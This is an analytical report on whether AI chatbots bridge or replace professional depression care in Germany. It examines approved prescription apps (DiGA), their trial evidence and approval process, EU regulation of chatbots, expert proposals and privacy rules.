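The evidence that chatbots serve as a bridge to professional care is weaker than supporters of the idea tend to assume. People do use chatbots while they wait for care, and a third of people with depression in the 2026 Barometer used self-help to bridge a wait. Döveling's article for the BzKJ, the German agency that protects young people in the media, describes studies in which adolescents who faced long waits or were wary of conventional services increasingly accepted mental health chatbots and reported some relief. A survey researcher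 quoted by Powell (2026), in *AI use surging for mental health help among young people*, thinks chatbots may help make up for the shortage of clinicians if their advice is sound. But chatbots are a bridge only if people go on to professional care. If a man on a waiting list feels a little better after five months of talking to ChatGPT and turns down the place he is offered, the chatbot has replaced that care, and he may not have noticed.

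What matters most is therefore what users do when care becomes available. Nobody appears to have studied this.

### What following up the respondents would show

The Foundation could ask its polling firm to recontact the 537 respondents with a diagnosis. The firm would ask those who considered a visit unnecessary which visit they meant, whether they had tried to get an appointment and whether they were in treatment at the time. With their consent, their health insurers could supply billing data on visits, which would be more reliable than memory.

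After a year, each meaning of "unnecessary" would leave a different pattern:

| What the follow-up finds | What "unnecessary" most likely meant |
|---|---|
| Fewer visits than similar patients, and worse symptoms | They needed a visit and didn't make it |
| Fewer visits, but symptoms no worse | They didn't need the visit |
| Repeated attempts to find a therapist, without success | They couldn't get the visit |
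| As many visits as similar patients | They held the opinion while in treatment |

"Similar patients" means people who were about equally ill in March, because those who thought they didn't need a doctor may have been healthier. The survey recorded who was in a depressive phase at the time, so a rough adjustment would be possible.

The groups are small, so a comparison between the 115 users who thought a visit unnecessary and the 70 who did not would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, even if everyone took part. Comparing all 185 users with the 352 other respondents who have a diagnosis would reduce the margin to about nine points, which is enough to detect a large drop in visits but not a small one.

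A cheaper step would be to add two questions to the next Barometer, which includes more than a thousand people with a diagnosis. The first would ask whether AI had ever prompted respondents to make an appointment, and the second whether they had ever skipped or cancelled one because of AI. Both would ask about specific actions, unlike the question behind the 62%.

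## Whether tested and regulated tools are a real alternative

Approved apps are a sound alternative to ChatGPT for adults who want to treat mild or moderate depression. Most of the apps with trial results reduce symptoms moderately, and their makers must follow stricter data rules than chatbot providers do. But at most about 1% of people with depression start one in a given year. The apps also work like courses, while the most common reason for using AI in the April survey was wanting someone to talk to.

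Stiftung Deutsche Depressionshilfe recommends approved DiGA or its own iFightDepression programme, writing that these have proved effective in studies and meet strict data protection requirements. A federal authority examines every DiGA before insurers pay for it. But iFightDepression was not in the official DiGA directory at the end of 2025, so the Foundation is vouching for its own product.

### How an app gets onto prescription

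The approval process has four steps, which GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), the national association of statutory health insurers, describes in its yearly report:

1. The maker obtains a CE mark for the app as a medical device, which shows that it meets EU safety rules. Only devices in the low and middle risk classes (I, IIa and IIb) qualify.
2. The maker applies to the Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices (BfArM). The institute has three months to check data protection, technical quality, ease of use and the evidence that patients benefit.
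3. If the evidence is sufficient, BfArM lists the app permanently. If not, it can list an app in class I or IIa provisionally for 12 months, provided the maker has a plan for a study.
4. BfArM can extend this trial period to 24 months. It then makes the listing permanent or removes the app.

The benefit can be medical, such as fewer symptoms, or it can be better management of the illness, for example through reminders to take medication. BfArM does not state how large the benefit is. Makers of new drugs, by contrast, have to show whether their product is better than an appropriate existing treatment, and by how much.

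Between 2020 and the end of 2025, BfArM listed 74 apps, only 14 of which had proof of benefit from the start. Of the 60 provisional apps, 34 later became permanent, 16 were removed from the list and ten were still in their trial period. Almost a third of the apps that finished their trial period (16 of 50) failed. One of these was MindDoc auf Rezept, a depression app whose trial had found an effect size of 0.43. That result came from a subgroup of a mixed sample, and about four in ten participants had dropped out.

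The Foundation's claim of proven effectiveness is therefore fair for permanently listed apps but wrong for provisional ones, and the release does not distinguish between them. A patient can check an app's status in BfArM's public directory.

The insurers want to abolish provisional listing. AOK-Bundesverband's *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen* (2026), a press release from the association of AOK insurers, likewise calls for stricter proof of benefit and an end to unregulated prices. Makers set their own price in the first year, on average €544, while negotiated prices average €227. The insurers have an interest in paying less, but they are right that patients currently receive some apps before anyone knows whether they work. But five of the six permanently listed depression apps started as provisional listings, and without provisional listing they might have reached patients later or not at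 all.

Patients can get a DiGA through a prescription from a doctor or psychotherapist, or by applying directly to their insurer with evidence of the diagnosis. The insurer sends an activation code, which the patient enters in the app, and the licence usually runs for 90 days. In 2025 patients typically took two working days to send in the prescription, insurers took one to issue the code, and patients took another four to use it. Treatment can therefore start within a week or two of seeing a doctor, whereas patients often wait months for psychotherapy.

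### What the trials of depression apps found

At the end of 2025, the directory listed seven general depression programmes and one, HelloBetter Diabetes, for people with both diabetes and depression. The whole directory has since grown from 58 apps to more than 60, according to Biselli's *Wie die Sicherheit von digitalen Gesundheitsanwendungen geprüft wird* (2026), an interview on the German digital rights site netzpolitik.org.

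The table shows the evidence for the seven as of March 2025. A higher effect size means a greater reduction in symptoms relative to the comparison group.

| Programme | Effect size | Compared with | Participants | Dropout (app group / comparison group) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deprexis | 0.51 | Mostly waiting lists | 2,901 in 12 trials | 28% in everyday use |
| elona therapy | 0.62 | Usual treatment | 283 | 4% / 12% |
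| edupression.com | 0.50 | Usual treatment plus a sham program | 250 | 44% / 39% |
| Novego | 0.30 | Waiting list | 358 | 31% / 25% |
| Selfapy | 1.41 | Waiting list and usual treatment | 250 | 23% / 47% |
| My7steps | 0.51 | Results from the literature | 253 | 3% overall |
| elona explore | Not known | Nothing | 32 | 3% |

An effect size of 0.5 corresponds to roughly three points on the PHQ-9, a 27-point depression questionnaire. The evidence is strongest for deprexis because it comes from many trials, although comparisons with waiting lists tend to overstate the app's benefit. Edupression.com had the most demanding comparison, a sham program, but so many people dropped out that the result is uncertain, and its maker had not published the data.

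Selfapy's effect is more than twice as large as any other in the table. However, about half of its comparison group and a quarter of the app's users left the study, so the researchers had to estimate many of the missing results. A different method could change the effect considerably. In elona explore's small study, PHQ-9 scores fell by eight points, but without a comparison group nobody can say how much of this was natural recovery. The app was still on trial at the end of 2025.

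The *DiGA-Report 2025* (2026) from the makers' association, Spitzenverband Digitale Gesundheitsversorgung, is more favourable. It cites an analysis that found makers had submitted randomised trials for all permanently listed apps. My7steps is now permanently listed, but in March 2025 its data came from a single group of patients, whose results researchers compared with published results for other patients. Either its maker has since submitted a randomised trial or the association's statement is too broad.

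Outside assessments could help patients choose, but they are slow. *Medizinische Begutachtung digitaler Gesundheitsanwendungen im Projekt „Trusted Health Apps“* (Thiele, 2025) assessed deprexis for the Bertelsmann foundation using data collected up to April 2023.

These results do not show that DiGA work better than ChatGPT. Kuta and colleagues found an effect of similar size for ordinary ChatGPT, and no trial has compared a depression DiGA with a general-purpose chatbot. But there is more evidence on deprexis, which researchers have tested on nearly fifty times as many participants as the 60 ChatGPT users behind that result.

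None of the seven is known to use a generative chatbot for treatment. In its *Infoblatt Fachkreise* (2026), GAIA advertises its program deprexis to doctors as therapy in an "interactive, virtual dialogue". In practice, the patient chooses from prepared answers and the program continues with text that its developers wrote in advance. This fixed script prevents the program from generating a dangerous reply about suicide, but it also means that a patient can't use it to talk through something that happened that day, such as a row with their sister.

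GAIA also notes in its leaflet that deprexis is approved for all degrees of severity. Under the national guideline, that does not make it a sufficient treatment for severe depression. Even a good DiGA can replace the chatbot but not the doctor, because DiGA are meant to supplement treatment.

### The evidence for iFightDepression

The Foundation's release cites no study of iFightDepression, but there is at least one randomised trial. Hegerl and colleagues published it in 2020, comparing guided iFightDepression with guided online relaxation exercises in about 350 people with mild to moderate symptoms. They found a small advantage for iFightDepression, in a stricter test than a comparison with a waiting list. But Hegerl chairs the organisation that distributes the programme, and no authority has judged whether the evidence is good enough, the way BfArM does for a DiGA.

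iFightDepression therefore plausibly works, but this is less certain than it is for deprexis. Its main advantage is that it is free, even for people without statutory insurance. Its main practical drawback is that patients are supposed to use it with guidance from a doctor or psychotherapist, and many people who turn to ChatGPT don't have one.

### Why ChatGPT does not need the same approval

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, treating or relieving a disease. The maker's label, instructions and advertising determine that purpose, regardless of how people use the product.

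Two companies can offer the same language model under different rules. A company that advertises it as a treatment for depression needs a CE mark and clinical evidence. One that calls it an assistant for everyday questions and tells users that it does not replace a doctor needs neither, even if both products give a patient the same reply.

This rule makes sense because no company could run a clinical trial for every use people find for its product, but it suits chatbots badly. OpenAI estimates how many users show signs of suicidal planning each week and has changed ChatGPT's replies to them, so it clearly knows about this use. That knowledge doesn't make ChatGPT a medical device, though advertising ChatGPT as a treatment would.

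The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose chatbots, and its duties take effect in stages. In December 2026 these are the relevant ones:

- Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people or by exploiting weaknesses due to age or disability.
- Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to document them. For the most powerful models, they must also assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.
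- Since August 2026, providers have had to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious.
- The strict "high-risk" duties for AI in medical devices are not yet in force. The original date was August 2027, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing it.

None of this requires a provider to show that its chatbot helps people with depression, or even that it is safe for them. The duty to tell users they are talking to an AI will also do little for the people in the April survey, because they already knew. Many of those with depression found knowing this oppressive.

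The EU's new product liability rules may have more effect. Member states must apply them from 9 December 2026, but only to products that reach the market after that date. The rules explicitly cover software and medically recognised psychological harm, so a user could claim compensation if a defective chatbot made them ill. The user would still have to convince a court that the chatbot was defective and caused the illness, which is hard when depression might have worsened without it.

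### What German experts want to change

On 9 June 2026 the federal agency for the protection of young people in the media (BzKJ) held an online round table with about 20 experts and representatives of OpenAI, Snap and Microsoft. The experts' recommendations, published in BzKJ's *Ergebnisse des digitalen Roundtables „Amicus Ex Machina. AI Chatbots and Youth“* (2026), go well beyond current law:

- Chatbots that answer questions about mental health should count as high-risk systems under the AI Act.
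- Providers should have to report incidents that affect the mental health of children and adolescents to a central body.
- An independent German study should test how chatbots respond when young people describe such problems, whether directly or through hints.

Participants also discussed time limits, less simulated emotion, faster referral to human help and a ban on training AI with children's conversations. The summary does not indicate that the three companies agreed to any of these measures.

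The high-risk proposal would close the gap that the intended-purpose rule leaves, but it would also make nearly all general-purpose chatbots high-risk systems, because every one of them can answer a question about mental health. Providers might respond by making their chatbots refuse such questions, which would take away a source of help that some people use. A narrower rule could cover only products with many users in distress and require their providers to publish test results.

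The reporting duty is easier to defend because it would produce evidence without restricting what chatbots can discuss. The AI Act already requires reports of serious incidents involving the most powerful models, but a teenager's gradual decline might never qualify as one. The independent study would cost little and could start without a new law. But these proposals are for minors, and most of the April survey's respondents are adults. The closest equivalent for adult patients is the DGPPN's demand for clear standards.

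### Who can read what a patient writes

A German psychotherapist who reveals a patient's secrets without permission commits a crime punishable by up to a year in prison or a fine. Therapists can also refuse to testify about their patients in criminal proceedings. They may disclose confidential information if the patient consents, or if nothing else would prevent serious danger, such as an imminent suicide.

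DiGA makers have no comparable professional tradition, but the DiGA regulation limits what they can do with health data. They need the patient's consent to process it and may use it only for specified purposes, such as running the app, proving its benefit and billing the insurer. They may not use the data for advertising.

Since 2025, makers have also needed a security certificate from the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). A testing laboratory examines the app, and the maker has to show, for example, that outside software components are up to date and that nobody can read or alter users' data without authorisation. But not all approved apps had been through the test by November 2026, according to Flora Schäfer and Björn Kaidel, the two security testers whom Biselli interviewed. Kaidel says makers often don't know how to meet the requirements. The Foundation is right that DiGA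 are subject to strict rules, but not every maker has yet shown that its app follows them.

Chatbot providers must comply with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Users in Germany can ask to see their data or have it deleted, and a provider needs explicit consent or another specific legal ground to process health information. But the regulation does not give conversations with ChatGPT the same protection as conversations with a therapist. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged in July 2025 that the company might have to hand over users' ChatGPT conversations in a lawsuit.

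How private a conversation is depends largely on the provider's terms and the user's settings. Under its 2025 terms for private users, OpenAI could train its models on conversations unless the user had switched this off. It normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and security reasons. Google said in its Gemini privacy notice that year that human reviewers read some conversations, and that it could keep those for up to three years even if the user deleted them. OpenAI's staff also review some chats that suggest a risk of suicide, as part of the Trusted Contact option. This could save a life, but it means that a stranger may read something very private.

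Chatbots are more private in one respect. A health insurer learns that a patient has had psychotherapy or redeemed a code for a depression app, but not what they tell Gemini. Someone who fears that a record of depression will make it harder to buy disability insurance may care more about this than about Google's reviewers.

### Safer, but little used

Insurers' figures give an upper estimate of about 56,000 people using depression DiGA in 2025, or 1.1% of the more than five million people in Germany who have depression each year. Patients redeemed 22,600 codes for deprexis that year and fewer than 13,700 for Selfapy's depression course, which was not among the ten most used DiGA. For the other depression apps, the estimate includes every code ever redeemed, not just those from 2025. In the April survey, 35% of younger people with a diagnosis had talked to a chatbot about their depression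 within a month.

Surveys seem to greatly overstate the use of DiGA in general. *Jeder Fünfte hat schon eine App auf Rezept erhalten* (Bitkom, 2026) reports that one in five people in Germany has received a prescription for an app, and *Apps auf Rezept* (Hesse, 2026) adds that 15% have redeemed one. That would be more than ten million of about 70 million adults, but insurers had counted only 1.6 million redeemed codes for all illnesses by the end of 2025, and some patients had redeemed several. Many respondents must have been thinking of other health apps, which is another reason to be careful with surveys about digital habits.

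Age is a further barrier. The deprexis programme is approved only for people aged 18 and over, which excludes the survey's 16- and 17-year-olds. Its average user is 42, older than anyone in the April survey.

Most patients have probably never been offered these apps, so low use does not mean that they tried and rejected them. Only 56% of people in Bitkom's survey had heard of apps on prescription. A depressed person also has to see a doctor, send off a form and enter a code before starting the first exercise. Patients leave 18% of all codes unused. In a trial of electronic prescriptions, which should have made the process easier, patients never forwarded 80% to 90% of the prescriptions to their insurer.

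The growth of one DiGA shows that access can improve. Patients redeemed 307,000 codes for Oviva Direkt, an obesity app, in 2025, more than twice as many as the year before. GKV-Spitzenverband attributes such growth largely to heavy advertising and to "prescription services", in which a patient fills in a short questionnaire and then has a video consultation with a doctor they have never met. The insurers object that this bypasses the patient's own doctor.

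That objection is serious for depression. A brief video call could miss an overactive thyroid or suicidal thoughts, so copying Oviva's approach would remove one of the main advantages of a regulated tool. It would be better for family doctors, who already write about half of all deprexis prescriptions, to offer an app when they diagnose depression and help the patient set it up. The practice could then call two weeks later to ask how it was going.

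Easier access won't help people who want a conversation. For them, a developer would have to build a generative chatbot for depression, test it and take it through the approval process. The Therabot trial showed that such a test is possible, and the pricing rules exempt DiGA that rely mainly on AI from the usual price ceilings. The chatbot would still need safeguards against harmful replies, and its maker would have to decide how to show that it remained safe after each change to the underlying model.

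Better data on how long patients keep using their apps should come first. Under a draft regulation from the health ministry, BfArM would publish results from everyday use. Starting in April 2027, makers would report how often and for how long patients use each app, how satisfied they are and how they rate their health. The insurers and the makers' associations oppose the plan, saying it would add bureaucracy without giving patients new information. But trial dropout ranges from 3% to 44% among these depression apps, and patients currently cannot find out which ones people still use after the first few weeks.
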